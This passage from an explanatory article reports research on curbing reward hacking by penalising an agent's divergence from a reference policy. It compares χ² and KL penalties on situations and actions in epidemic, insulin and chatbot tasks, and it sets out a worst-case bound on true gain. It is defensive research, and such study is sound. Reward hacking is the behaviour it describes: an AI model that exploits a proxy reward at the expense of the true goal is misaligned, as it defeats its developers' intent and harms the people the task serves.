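| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

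Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the reference policy. Penalising only actions barely helped in the epidemic simulation and did not help in the insulin one. Penalising situations as well as actions improved the results in all four simulations, and χ² did better than KL with this combined penalty. When the penalty covered situations alone, χ² and KL each did better in two of the four.

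Agents that stayed close to the reference policy lost little of the possible improvement in some tasks and a lot in others. With the χ² penalty on situations and actions, the insulin agent achieved about 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought, while the epidemic agent achieved only 11%.

The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, because the reply does not affect the situation it will face next. In that setting, χ² beat KL by 0.13, but this is weak evidence because the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. The "true" reward was also a larger reward model's score, not a human judgement. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between the two kinds of penalty to matter more for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because their early actions affect later situations.

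They also chose the best penalty weight using the true reward, which real developers can't do. However, χ² penalties and penalties on situations tended to work well over a wider range of weights, so a rough guess might be good enough. If harm is observable, a developer could instead adjust the weight during use, as Calibrated Collective Oversight does.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further by training the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their bound, in the same units, is

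true gain ≥ r · proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

For the quantilizer with q = 0.5, this guarantees an improvement of 0.177, and the actual improvement is 0.184. The bound is so close partly because the example has only three behaviours. In five environments, their agents did better than those of Laidlaw and colleagues under the worst-case reward. They also developed a version for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, which lets designers see the features the worst case depends on.

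Designers still have to choose r, and a lower value makes the agent more cautious. The method also can't assess behaviour that never occurs under the reference policy. The correlation places no limit on how bad such behaviour might be, so an agent that plans for the worst case has to avoid it, even if it would be an improvement.
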